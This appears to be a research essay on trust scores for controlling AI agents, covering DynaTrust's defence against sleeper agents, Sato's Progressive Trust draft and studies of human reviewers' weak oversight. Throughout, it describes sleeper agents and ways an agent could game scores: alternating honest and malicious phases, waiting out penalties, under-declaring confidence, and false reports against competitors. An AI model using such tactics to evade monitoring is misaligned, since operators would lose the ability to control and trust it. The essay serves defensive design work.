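In 1992 Quebec also began to charge higher insurance premiums to drivers with points, and violations fell by 15%. Dionne and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison, so other changes may have contributed. The premiums rose in steps, with drivers charged $50 for up to three points, $100 for four to seven, and so on. Just before renewal, another violation raised the expected premium by about $48 for a driver with two points, but by only about $3 for a driver with four, because few single offences carried enough points to reach the next step. An operator who restricts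 an agent in steps would create similar gaps, where another violation adds almost nothing to the expected penalty.

### What carries over to AI agents

The arithmetic of windows and limits is the same for agents as for drivers, but the evidence on deterrence does not carry over directly. Drivers near a limit are careful because they know roughly how many points they have and want to keep driving. An agent has no reason to change its behaviour at the 14th point if it cannot see its own record or if its choices do not depend on its future permissions. The limit may still influence the agent's operator, who loses the agent's work during a suspension and can repair the agent before that happens.

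A points counter can stop a faulty agent whatever its motives, just as a ban can stop a reckless driver, but only after the agent has committed enough violations to reach the limit. A fast agent may do that in seconds, and may commit more violations before a slow judge has reported the first.

The passage of time is also a weaker reason to restore an agent's trust score than a driver's licence. A suspended driver may reflect or grow older, but an unchanged model will have the same fault in six months. Quebec makes drivers pass a new exam after a suspension, and a quarter of them fail at the first attempt. A similar test would suit agents well. Measuring the penalty window in actions rather than time also prevents an agent from clearing its record by standing idle, as a French driver can by leaving the car at home.

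Some drivers also keep points off their own records by getting someone else to take the blame. The Connexion, a newspaper in France, describes an illegal online trade in which people offer to do this. Britain gives six points for failing to identify the driver, twice the minimum for speeding, so concealing a minor speeding offence can bring more points than admitting it. An operator could likewise penalise an agent more heavily for a missing or altered log entry than for the violation it might conceal.

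## DynaTrust: a Bayesian score that counts violations more heavily

A Bayesian score can weigh an agent's whole record, good and bad, whereas a points counter gives no credit for good conduct and a fast moving average soon loses all trace of it. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian score to defend teams of language-model agents against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour. The score is a variant of a method designed for online trading more than twenty years ago.

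### The Beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, wanted to predict from a trader's past how often the trader would behave well in future. Their prediction is

score = a / (a + b)

where *a* is the number of good actions plus 1, and *b* is the number of bad actions plus 1. The two extra counts are the prior, meaning the assumption from which the calculation starts before there is any evidence. They give every newcomer a score of 0.5. In Jøsang and Ismail's own example, seven good outcomes and one bad one make *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, so the score is 0.8.

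The method is named after the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate of good behaviour is, given the counts. The score is the average of that curve, and the curve's width shows how certain the score is. With *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.52 and 0.97. With *a* = 800 and *b* = 200, the score is still 0.8, but the range narrows to between about 0.78 and 0.82. An operator who stores both counts can therefore demand certainty as well as a high score, such as by requiring the lower end of the range to exceed 0.7.

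Jøsang and Ismail also let a single transaction count as partly good and partly bad, and let valuable transactions count for more than trivial ones. In Microsoft's toolkit, an agent can earn a high score through easy tasks, and weighting by value would help with this weakness.

### Adding a penalty multiplier

In DynaTrust, an acceptable action adds 1 to *a*, while a violation adds a penalty multiplier *m* to *b*. A second factor increases both updates for critical tasks, such as writing code. If all of an agent's tasks are equally critical, this factor does not affect its long-run score.

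Li and colleagues say only that *m* is much greater than 1, and they start every agent at a score of 1.0. The calculations below use *m* = 10 and instead start both *a* and *b* at 1.

On the single-lapse record, the first 100 acceptable actions bring the score to 0.990, and the violation lowers it to 0.902. Another 100 acceptable actions raise it only to 0.948, and regaining 0.99 takes about 1,000. The moving average in Microsoft's toolkit falls almost as far but regains 0.99 after only 22 acceptable actions.

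The steady violator adds 9 to *a* and 10 to *b* in every ten actions, so its score settles at 9/19, or 0.47. DynaTrust isolates only agents whose scores fall below 0.3, so it never isolates the steady violator.

The same reasoning gives the tolerated violation rate for any limit. If a share *v* of an agent's actions are violations, then in the long run *a* grows in proportion to 1 − v and *b* in proportion to mv. The score therefore approaches

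(1 − v) / ((1 − v) + mv)

Setting this equal to the limit *L* and solving for *v* gives

tolerated violation rate = (1 − L) / ((1 − L) + mL)

| Limit | Tolerated violation rate (*m* = 10) | Acceptable actions a new agent needs to survive its first violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 10 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 25 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 98 |

A strict limit disadvantages new agents. One violation in its first 25 actions puts an agent below 0.7, even if it would never have committed another. New agents also start at 0.5, so an operator who sets the limit higher than that needs a grace period or a more generous prior. To isolate the steady violator while keeping the limit at 0.3, an operator would need a multiplier above 21.

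*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves the long-run formula and notes that a multiplier above 1 always pushes the score below the agent's true rate of good behaviour. An agent that behaves acceptably 90% of the time scores 0.75 with a multiplier of 3, and 0.47 with a multiplier of 10. The paper calls this conservative, which is fair, but the score no longer estimates a probability. The range around the score also loses its meaning, because with a multiplier of 10 one violation counts as ten observations. An operator who wants to know how certain a score is should also keep the unweighted counts.

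Li and colleagues credit the multiplier with making trust slow to build and quick to lose. I think it does less than that suggests. Apart from the prior, a score stays above the limit *L* as long as the agent has at least *mL*/(1 − *L*) acceptable actions for each violation. With *m* = 10 and a limit of 0.3, that is about 4.3. A plain Beta score with no multiplier and a limit of 0.81 also requires about 4.3, so it would isolate the same established agents at almost the same moment. The multiplier matters mainly for newcomers, who start above a limit of 0.3 but below one of 0.81. It also matters when the score is used for something other than isolation. DynaTrust weights agents' votes on one another's conduct by trust, so the steady violator's vote would count for 0.47 instead of 0.90.

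### What judging errors do to honest agents

A multiplier applies to the judge's false alarms as well as to real violations. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable actions, the score of an agent that never breaks a rule settles at 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.2), or 0.83. At 5%, the score settles at 0.66, which would exclude the agent under a limit of 0.7.

On the single-lapse record, the false flags from a 2% error rate lower the final score from 0.95 to about 0.79, a much larger drop than the violation caused.

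The tolerated violation rate must therefore be well above the judge's false-flag rate. A limit of 0.3 leaves plenty of room but tolerates 19% violations. Suppose the judge flags 2% of acceptable actions and misses half of all violations. A faultless agent then scores 0.83 and the steady violator 0.58, so a limit of 0.7 separates them. With a false-flag rate of 5%, the same limit would exclude both.

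A judge also misreads some agents more often than others. An agent that tests software for security holes will handle a lot of code that looks malicious, so a judge looking for malicious instructions will probably flag it more often than it would flag an agent that writes documentation. A single limit for both would then penalise the security tester for doing its job. Measuring the judge's error rate separately for each kind of work would show whether this happens.

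### Why old evidence has to fade

DynaTrust's published rule does not discount old evidence, so an agent can use past good conduct to offset violations at any later time. With *m* = 10 and a limit of 0.3, every 4.3 acceptable actions offset one violation. After 10,000 acceptable actions, it would take 2,334 violations in a row to bring the agent's score below the limit. This is a serious flaw in a defence against sleeper agents, which work by building up trust first. The flaw makes little difference in a test of 100 turns, but it would matter a great deal for an agent that runs for months.

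Jøsang and Ismail had already provided a remedy, which is to multiply the accumulated good and bad evidence by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.99, a result loses half its weight after 69 further actions, and the evidence from acceptable actions never totals more than 100, however many there are. The agent with 10,000 acceptable actions would then fall below 0.7 after five consecutive violations and below 0.3 after about 21.

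Forgetting also helps an agent recover. On the single-lapse record, the agent regains its earlier score after about 290 acceptable actions, compared with about 1,010 without forgetting. The steady violator gains almost nothing because its good and bad evidence fade together, and its score stays between 0.46 and 0.49. Nipu and colleagues show that the long-run score does not depend on the forgetting factor, so the formula for the tolerated violation rate still holds.

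Jøsang and Ismail show that a low forgetting factor also caps the score an agent can reach. If the prior stays fixed while the evidence fades, a perfect agent can score at most 0.99 with a factor of 0.99, and at most 0.92 with a factor of 0.9. With the lower factor, a minimum score of 0.95 would exclude every agent.

Chance also affects a score more when its memory is short. With a factor of 0.99 and a judge that wrongly flags 2% of acceptable actions, an honest agent's score averages about 0.83, but clusters of false flags would push it below 0.7 about 3% of the time. If a single drop below the limit means permanent isolation, every honest agent will eventually be isolated. A factor closer to 1 makes these drops rarer but slows the score's response to a real change in behaviour.

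An agent that knows about the fading can also exploit it. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) tested this with devices that alternated between supplying false and honest data. Under an ordinary exponential average, the attackers quickly regained their scores during each honest phase. An alternative rule gave more weight to past scores when they were low, so the attackers' scores stayed low, rising only very slowly even during a long honest phase.

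Another way to discourage such alternation is to let good evidence fade faster than bad. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) does this for computers that share video, partly because a user whose high score never faded would have less and less reason to behave. In the long run, slower fading for violations has the same effect as a larger multiplier. If good evidence fades with a factor of 0.99 and bad evidence with 0.999, each violation counts for ten times as long as a good action, so a multiplier of 10 acts like one of 100. The tolerated violation rate at a limit of 0.3 then falls from 19% to about 2%, and an honest agent would score only 0.33 if the judge wrongly flagged 2% of its acceptable actions.

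### Fading while an agent is idle

A forgetting factor applied at each action leaves an idle agent's score unchanged. Designers who want evidence to fade with time have to decide what should happen to an idle agent's score. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, shrinks both counts by the same proportion over time. An idle agent keeps its score, but the score becomes less certain, so the agent's next few results change it more.

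In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) let scores drift back to 0.5 instead. Their system, Cairn, collects agents' ratings of tools, data sources and other agents. These ratings lose half their weight every three days. Cairn also reports a confidence value with each score, so users can tell an unrated agent from a mediocre one.

Because scores drift towards 0.5, a bad agent can raise its score by doing nothing. With ratings equivalent to 22 good and 76 bad results, an idle agent's score would rise from about 0.24 to above 0.3 in just over eight days. Chard and colleagues saw this in simulations with agents that answered correctly at first and then always wrongly. Cairn detected 95% of them within the simulated period. These agents then received little work while the evidence against them faded. When they began to receive work again, they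 gave more wrong answers and were soon flagged again.

This cycle is wasteful, but cutting off low-scoring agents worked worse in the same simulations. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified persistent liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00 (F1 combines the share of liars found with the share of accusations that are correct). When agents worked only with partners that had a score of at least 0.5 and enough evidence behind it, the F1 score fell to 0.07. The liars got no more work, so they didn't receive the further ratings that would have exposed them. An operator could avoid this by giving harmless test tasks to agents it doubts.

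### Penalties that escalate

With a fixed multiplier, an agent can always sustain some rate of violations indefinitely. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, prevent this by making each violation lower the score more than the last. Their score measures how reliably an agent reports rule-breaking by others, and it falls when the agent makes false reports, which agents can use to get their competitors removed.

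With DynaTrust's prior, a limit of 2/3 and a fixed multiplier of 3, an agent could make almost one false report in every seven indefinitely and stay above the limit. Under the escalating rule, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, so any constant share of false reports eventually drives the score to zero. In 1,000 reports, an agent could make about 18 false ones and stay above the limit, compared with about 143 under the fixed multiplier.

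Ye and Steinhardt tested the escalating rule with language-model agents in three simulated settings, which were social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. The rule separated good agents from bad ones better than a plain Beta score in 10 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. They did not run a version with a fixed multiplier, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the improvement came from escalation. A starting penalty of 1 was never the best of the four values they tried for the escalating rule.

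Escalating penalties are dangerous when the judge makes mistakes, because they drive honest agents' scores to zero as well. Suppose the first violation carries a penalty of 10, the second 20 and so on, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable actions. A faultless agent's score would fall below 0.3 after about 1,100 actions. Ye and Steinhardt's mathematical analysis leaves out errors by the judge, and their simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so this slow decline had little time to develop.

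Letting the number of past violations fade along with the other evidence would solve much of this problem. With a forgetting factor of 0.99 and a limit of 0.3, the tolerated violation rate would be about 4%, the same as with a fixed multiplier and a limit of 0.7. The steady violator would be below the limit at its fourth violation. But a new agent would need only about four acceptable actions to survive its first violation, instead of 25. I would choose this version over a stricter limit because it is lenient towards a first violation without tolerating frequent ones.

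### How DynaTrust performed

DynaTrust checks the instructions that agents send one another. A small language model first screens each instruction and passes those that are clearly harmless. The rest go to a jury of agents with relevant roles and high enough trust scores. Each juror rates the risk and reports its confidence, and its vote is weighted by its trust score times that confidence. The jury's verdict decides whether the instruction goes through, and the outcome of the check updates the sender's score.

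Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on four frameworks for running teams of agents (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev), each with five language models. They used five ordinary coding tasks for every attack. Some of the coding agents were sleepers, which behaved normally until a trigger and then inserted harmful instructions or code.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Benign tasks completed | Benign tasks wrongly flagged |
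|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

These figures exclude the attacks, about 7%, that the language models refused on their own. AgentShield, a rival defence that judges each exchange separately, blocked 48.7%.

In a workload of 500 benign tasks and 100 attacks, DynaTrust would complete 92 more tasks than immediate isolation and block two or three fewer attacks. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a successful attack means some broken code, but not if it means a stolen customer database. Li and colleagues do not say whether the agents removed by immediate isolation were replaced, as they are in DynaTrust. If they were not, the missing agents may explain part of the difference in completed tasks.

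The trust score was responsible for only some of DynaTrust's success. When Li and colleagues ran the system without trust updating, it still blocked 80% of attacks on average across the 20 combinations of framework and model, compared with 92% for the full version. Wrongly flagged tasks rose from 2.4% to 6.6% without it. Updating trust therefore improved both results at once, which a stricter or more lenient jury could not have done. The improvement in blocked attacks ranged from about 5 to 21 percentage points.

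The benchmark is also evidence that the real multiplier was higher than 10. With a multiplier of 10, a sleeper that attacked on every sixth task would settle at a score of 0.33, and DynaTrust would never isolate it. To isolate it, DynaTrust would need a multiplier of about 12 or more.

In a longer test, Li and colleagues followed one sleeper agent through a 100-turn workload that included 20 attacks. The agent's score dropped sharply at attacks such as those on turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered in between. It did not fall below 0.3 until turn 69, when it reached 0.226. The jury could still block individual instructions before then, but any attack it missed came from an agent that was still a full member of the team.

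Li and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The jury works only if most of its members are honest, so a group of malicious agents that dominated one subject could approve one another's instructions. Those approvals would also raise their trust scores and give their later votes more weight. The voting also adds delay and cost, which could be a problem in large systems that need quick answers.

Nipu and colleagues object to DynaTrust's use of a single score because an agent's politeness and cooperation can hide a decline in the reliability of its factual claims. They keep five Beta scores instead, and a low score for factual reliability lowers the other four. The combined score stays close to the weakest of the five, which has much the same effect as setting a minimum score for each dimension.

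In the DynaTrust simulation, an agent's factual reliability fell from about 0.9 to 0.3 while its behaviour stayed cooperative. The system withdrew the agent's permission after 3.1 steps on average. With the simulation's settings, the factual score alone would need ten steps or more to fall to the limit of 0.55, so the combined score must have been only slightly above the limit before reliability fell. An honest agent in that position could lose its permission through ordinary bad luck.

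A correct score also has no effect unless something acts on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents negotiate repeatedly in groups of five, one of which was secretly trying to make the talks fail. Agents that kept trust scores identified the saboteur within a few games, but they reached more agreements only when the experimenters told them how to use the scores. The agreement rate then rose by up to 23 percentage points. DynaTrust avoids this problem because software applies the isolation limit instead of leaving it to the other agents' judgement.

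### Replacing an agent with a clean copy

DynaTrust replaces an isolated agent without human involvement and never restores it. It creates a copy with the same role and abilities, discards the old agent's memory, gives the copy a clean trust score and connects it to the same agents. In the 100-turn test, the copy had a score of about 0.95 within its first three turns, and it blocked a renewed attack at turn 89.

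The great advantage of replacement is that it limits the harm from mistakes. If DynaTrust isolates an honest agent by accident, the team loses that agent's memory of the task but can keep working. Older designs were often harsher. *A Survey on Reputation and Trust-Based Systems for Wireless Communication Networks* (2010) describes one system, Pathrater, which could not restore a device it had wrongly classed as misbehaving, and another, CONFIDANT, which readmitted such devices only as their bad reputation faded.

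Giving a copy of an agent a clean score is justified when the fault was in something that wasn't copied. For example, if an attacker planted false instructions in the original agent's memory, a copy made without that memory lacks the cause of the old violations, so they are poor evidence about the copy.

If the fault is in the agent's model or its written role, the copy has it too. A model trained to misbehave on a trigger will still respond to that trigger after its memory is erased, and an agent whose role encourages it to break rules will also keep misbehaving. By replacing such an agent, the defence itself resets the agent's identity. The faulty agent regains trust each time it runs out, and its violation rate never improves.

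The experiment cannot show how well replacement works in such cases. Li and colleagues created their sleepers by assigning ordinary agents to attack with harmful text generated by a separate language model. The model that did the agents' normal work did not produce the attacks, so a copy without the assignment was bound to be clean.

An operator could distinguish the two cases by testing the copy on the inputs that preceded the violations, in a test environment, before connecting it to the team. If the copy misbehaves again, the memory was not the cause. If it behaves well, that is weaker evidence that the memory was the cause, because the inputs may not include the trigger. The operator should therefore also count isolations for each combination of model and role, and stop automatic replacement after the second isolation. A copy could start with a trust score of 0.5 instead of 1.0 and do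 only low-risk tasks until it has its own record, and a person could decide whether to give it the old agent's authority.

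## The Progressive Trust draft: fading scores and human approval

DynaTrust lets software isolate an agent and replace it with a clean copy without human involvement. In Sato's Progressive Trust draft, software only measures conduct and recommends changes, and a person must approve every increase in authority. The draft's scores also fade while an agent is idle, so agents with good records lose some trust and agents with bad records regain some.

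Sato's Progressive Trust draft is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's standards body, announced version 03 on its mailing list on 5 September 2026 (IETF, *I-D Action*, 2026), and no newer version had appeared by early December. Such drafts expire after six months unless renewed. The status page for the previous version listed no official responsible for it and no formal route to publication. The draft contains a worked example about a travel-booking agent, with invented figures, but no experiments.

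### Five properties and a signed log

In Sato's system, a software gate checks each action against the operator's rules before the action happens and logs the outcome. The system calculates five scores between 0 and 1 from that log, and each starts at a baseline of 0.5.

| Property | What it measures | Weight in the composite | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches what the gate permits | 30% | 60 days |
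| Judgment | Whether the agent asks a person for help at the right moments | 25% | 45 days |
| Effectiveness | How often the agent reaches its declared goal | 20% | 30 days |
| Precision | How rarely the agent has to undo its own actions | 15% | 30 days |
| Adaptability | How often the agent successfully corrects a refused request | 10% | 45 days |

Only precision has a complete formula. By default, it divides the share of actions that the agent reversed by 5% and subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum score of 0. If the agent has to undo the violation in the single-lapse record, its precision falls from 1.00 to 0.80 and climbs back to 0.90 over the next 100 actions. The steady violator reverses 10% of its actions and scores 0. A minimum precision of 0.7 would allow a reversal rate of up to 1.5%. Sato's example does not follow the formula. It gives an agent with one reversal in 47 actions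 a precision of 0.90, but the formula gives 0.57.

For the other four properties, the draft labels events "positive" or "strongly negative" without attaching numbers, so nobody can calculate a tolerated violation rate. Even so, the definitions allow the steady violator to score well if the gate refuses every violation. If the agent declares 90% confidence in each action, it is right nine times in ten, which Sato describes as perfect calibration and which earns a self-assessment score of 1.0. If it corrects each refused request, it also gets the full score for adaptability. Its precision stays at 1.0 because refused actions never happen and so never need reversing.

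As a check on this agent, the draft counts a refusal after a declared confidence of 0.80 or more as strongly negative, and any strongly negative event rules out a recommendation of more authority for 30 days. But the agent can avoid this penalty by declaring low confidence whenever it expects a refusal, because such refusals count as neutral. Sato argues that this trick brings no benefit because neutral events earn nothing, but avoiding a strongly negative event is itself a benefit.

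The judgment score depends on the reviewer's behaviour as well as the agent's. If an agent asks for help and the person approves within 30 seconds, the system treats the request as trivial and lowers the score slightly. A slower approval raises it. A hurried reviewer can therefore lower the score of an agent that was right to ask. If the agent urgently needs a decision and nobody answers in time, the system counts the event as strongly negative.

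Sato's Progressive Trust draft protects the evidence well. An operator can rebuild every score from the signed log. Revoked sessions still count, because otherwise an agent could provoke a revocation to escape a bad mark. Operators may change the half-lives, but the system must log each change and every score it alters. This makes it possible to detect, but not prevent, an operator slowing the fading to keep scores high.

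### The 20-session minimum and the composite score

The system may recommend more authority only if each of the five scores is based on at least 20 sessions. That is a modest number, because an agent that breaks a rule in one session out of ten has a 12% chance of completing 20 sessions without breaking one.

An agent can only demonstrate adaptability after a refusal, so the minimum, read literally, requires refusals in 20 separate sessions before an agent can qualify for promotion. This would exclude an agent that never asks for anything forbidden, even though the steady violator would easily meet the condition. Sato's example does not follow the literal reading. After 30 sessions, the booking agent has asked for help three times, all appropriately, and the system recommends an increase on the grounds that every score has enough sessions. Three appropriate requests out of three are compatible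 with a true rate of appropriate requests anywhere between about 0.40 and 0.99.

The composite is a weighted average of the five scores, meant for people to read. Sato forbids using it as the only basis for automatically changing an agent's authority, because agents with different faults can have the same composite. An agent that finishes its work but is overconfident needs a different response from one that knows its limits but often has to undo things. All five scores must therefore reach their own thresholds before an agent is recommended for more authority. These thresholds work like the minimum scores that would fix Microsoft's weighted sum.

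Despite the ban, the composite score alone could still cut an agent's authority. A score that fades below a set limit can trigger a recommendation to reduce authority, and operators may apply the least urgent reductions automatically. An operator can prevent this by classing every such reduction above the least urgent level.

### How scores fade

Whereas a forgetting factor works action by action, Sato's scores fade with time. With smooth fading, a score after *t* idle days is

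0.5 + (old score − 0.5) × 0.5^(t/H)

where *H* is the half-life, the time in which the gap between the score and the baseline halves. A score of 0.90 with a half-life of 30 days is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.64 after 45 idle days. A score of 0.20 moves the other way and reaches 0.35 after 30 days, although the agent has done nothing.

That second result exposes a contradiction in the draft. One rule forbids a score from increasing without new evidence, but another requires a score below the baseline to drift up towards it. A programmer can't follow both for an agent at 0.20, so one system might keep the score there while another raises it to 0.35. Limiting the first rule to scores above the baseline would remove the contradiction, but it would also let agents regain trust just by waiting.

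The draft also does not specify the shape of the curve. It requires only that at least half of the gap between a score and 0.5 disappear within one half-life, so a system that reset every score to 0.5 after a single idle day would comply. In Sato's example, in which the booking agent is idle for 45 days, only the judgment and adaptability scores match the formula.

| Score | Before | Draft's figure after 45 days | Smooth half-life |
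|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Effectiveness | 0.87 | 0.685 | 0.63 |
| Precision | 0.93 | 0.715 | 0.65 |
| Composite | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The figures for effectiveness and precision are correct for 30 days, as if fading stopped after one half-life. The self-assessment figure would need a half-life of about 108 days instead of 60. All of these figures satisfy the loose rule, so two compliant systems could reach different results on whether this agent passes a limit of 0.7.

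Each score has its own clock, which restarts whenever the agent does something relevant to that score. An agent can therefore work every day and still see its judgment score fade because it had no reason to ask for help. One of the draft's sample policies lets an agent adjust important network routes only if its judgment score is at least 0.80. An agent at 0.88 would lose that permission after about 15 days without asking for help. A needless request would restart the clock but earn the agent a slightly negative mark.

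### Should an idle agent's score change?

An idle agent may return to different tools, rules and tasks, which makes its old record less predictive. Designers disagree about where a fading score should end up. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) covers skills, which are add-ons that give agents new abilities. Without updates, a skill's score halves every 69 days, approaching zero, because unmaintained software accumulates unfixed security holes. *ReputationChain* (2026), a design for rating firms in supply chains, instead fades scores towards a neutral value, on the grounds that fading to zero would treat inactivity as failure.

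Both positions make sense for their subjects. An abandoned add-on becomes more dangerous as attackers discover its flaws, but a supplier doesn't become worse just because it has had no recent orders. An AI agent can resemble either. If its model, tools and instructions stay the same, its skills don't decline with disuse, and a good record remains good evidence for the same kind of work. Elapsed time is then only a rough indicator of whether something has changed, which is what matters. An operator who let old evidence expire at each version change, as Mittal proposes, could make scores fade slowly between changes. Microsoft's toolkit deducts points for every idle hour, which is much too fast.

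The case for letting bad scores rise is weaker. After 30 idle days, an operator knows less about how an agent at 0.20 would behave now, but has no new evidence that it has improved. If the operator suspends agents below 0.3, this agent's score would be back above the limit after about 18 idle days.

Sato's baseline limits the damage from upward drift. Waiting can never lift an agent above 0.5, the score of a newcomer, and operators can set the thresholds for risky work well above that. The Progressive Trust draft also acknowledges that an agent with a new identity starts with an empty record. A bad agent that can easily get a new identity therefore gains nothing by waiting, since it could return to 0.5 at once by registering again. But upward drift removes much of the benefit of making new identities hard to get.

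*ReputationChain* reduces the problem by letting scores fade more slowly when they rest on more evidence. If an agent's long record doubled the half-life of its score from 30 to 60 days, waiting 30 days would still raise the score, but only from 0.20 to 0.29.

### Keeping the score and widening the range

*Elo vs Glicko* (Kaloumenos, 2012) describes an alternative from chess. In the Glicko rating system, an idle player's rating stays the same while a second number, which measures the rating's uncertainty, grows. Glickman, who invented the system, notes in *Glicko-Boost* that players with uncertain ratings typically gain or lose more after new results. The protocol in *Deliberative Curation* treats idle agents in much the same way.

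Suppose an agent's score of 0.20 comes from weighted counts of 8 good and 32 bad actions, and both counts halve every 30 days. After 90 idle days, the counts are 1 and 4. The score is still 0.20, but the 95% range for the true rate has widened from 0.09–0.34 to 0.01–0.60. Good behaviour now raises the score faster. Ten good actions would bring it to 0.73, compared with 0.36 before the idle period.

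An operator can go further and base permissions on the lower end of the range. The table compares this approach with drifting scores for two agents, one starting at 0.90 and the other at 0.20. Both have 40 weighted observations and a half-life of 30 days.

| Idle days | Good agent, drifting score | Good agent, lower end of range | Bad agent, drifting score | Bad agent, lower end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
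| 0 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The good agent still loses permissions if it stays idle, as Sato wants, and the bad agent gains nothing by waiting. This removes the contradiction between the two rules, because the lower end falls in both cases. The drawback is that newcomers, who have no evidence, start near zero and need a supervised trial period, though they need one under the 20-session minimum anyway.

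Sato's system already stores the number of sessions behind each score, but the draft has no rule that reduces this number over time. An agent that returns after a year would still satisfy the 20-session minimum with year-old sessions.

Chard and colleagues found that when software in their system stored an agent's score, the stored copy showed no fading until the next rating arrived, and then showed all of it at once. Fading scores therefore need to be recalculated at each decision. Sato requires this whenever an agent asks a person for help.

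### Who may change an agent's authority

An agent's credential sets a ceiling on its authority, from 1 to 3. The system recommends raising the ceiling by one when all five scores have reached their thresholds, none is declining, and no strongly negative event has occurred for 30 days. A person must approve the increase with a digital signature and then issue a new credential. Operators cannot switch this requirement off.

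Below the ceiling, an agent may gain a good deal of practical freedom without a new signature, because operators can write rules that depend on its scores. In one of Sato's examples, an agent may read health data once its self-assessment score reaches 0.75 and its judgment score reaches 0.70. The credential, which a person approved beforehand, must already allow access to such data, but the access begins automatically. Operators can also let high-scoring agents work with fewer confirmations.

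The draft is inconsistent about automatic reductions. In the introduction, Sato writes that operators may make reductions automatic after strongly negative signals, but the detailed rules permit this only at "advisory", the lowest of three urgency levels. Strongly negative events, such as a session that ends because of a policy violation, produce recommendations at the highest level, which a person must approve. The system should notify that person immediately, but the draft sets no deadline and has no fallback if nobody answers. One of the triggers is an unanswered request for urgent help, so the system may notify the same person who just failed to respond.

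There are good reasons to involve people in cuts. A cut revokes credentials that the agent has passed on to other agents, so one false alarm could stop a whole team. It could also interrupt a job at a bad moment, and Sato points out that a half-finished network change can be worse than either finishing or never starting. But these reasons also apply to mild cuts, which the draft allows software to make. While a cut awaits approval, the gate still checks every action and an operator can revoke a session directly, so the danger comes from harmful actions that the gate permits.

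Requiring human approval for increases in trust is easier to defend, because a mistaken increase gives an unreliable agent more power, while a delayed one is usually just inconvenient. But approval helps only if the reviewer notices the mistakes.

### How well do people review agents' requests?

A signature proves only that a person approved an increase, and recent studies give reason to doubt that the person examined the evidence.

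*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the largest experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these factors than the low overall rejection rate.

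People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. The requests were in plain language and the study took about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue.

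Fewer requests did not make people more careful. Yan let one group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, and they chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules. This group received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. The comparison is imperfect because participants' own rules determined which requests they saw, and Yan recruited some of this group separately. It still suggests that asking rarely, as Sato's system would, is not enough to ensure careful answers.

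Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to the quality of their reviews. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers check code from an agent that sometimes made mistakes the visible tests did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Sato hopes trust scores will let people decide "in seconds", which seems unwise for important decisions.

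A recent success also appeared to make the programmers less vigilant. Right after a visible failure, they caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes, but when one correct task came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the pattern suggests a problem for Progressive Trust, which recommends an increase only after a month without a serious warning. The reviewer then sees a summary of the agent's strong record just when scepticism would be most useful.

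Careless approvals can also count toward the score. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Sato's system treats an absent-minded approval that takes 40 seconds as proof that the agent was right to ask.

These experiments mostly concern single actions, and people may take a change of authority more seriously. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A promotion is more like a plan, since it is rarer and has larger consequences. Human supervision can also work when people are willing to stop the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising an agent on manipulative websites were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when something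 looked odd. Supervising took attention, and some people missed actions while switching between the agent's plan and its screen.

The workload can still grow beyond what people can handle. If an operator has 1,000 agents and each produces one recommendation a month, reviewers face about 45 every working day, which is a full-time job at ten minutes each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can begin long before any failure reveals it. Attackers could also cause it deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

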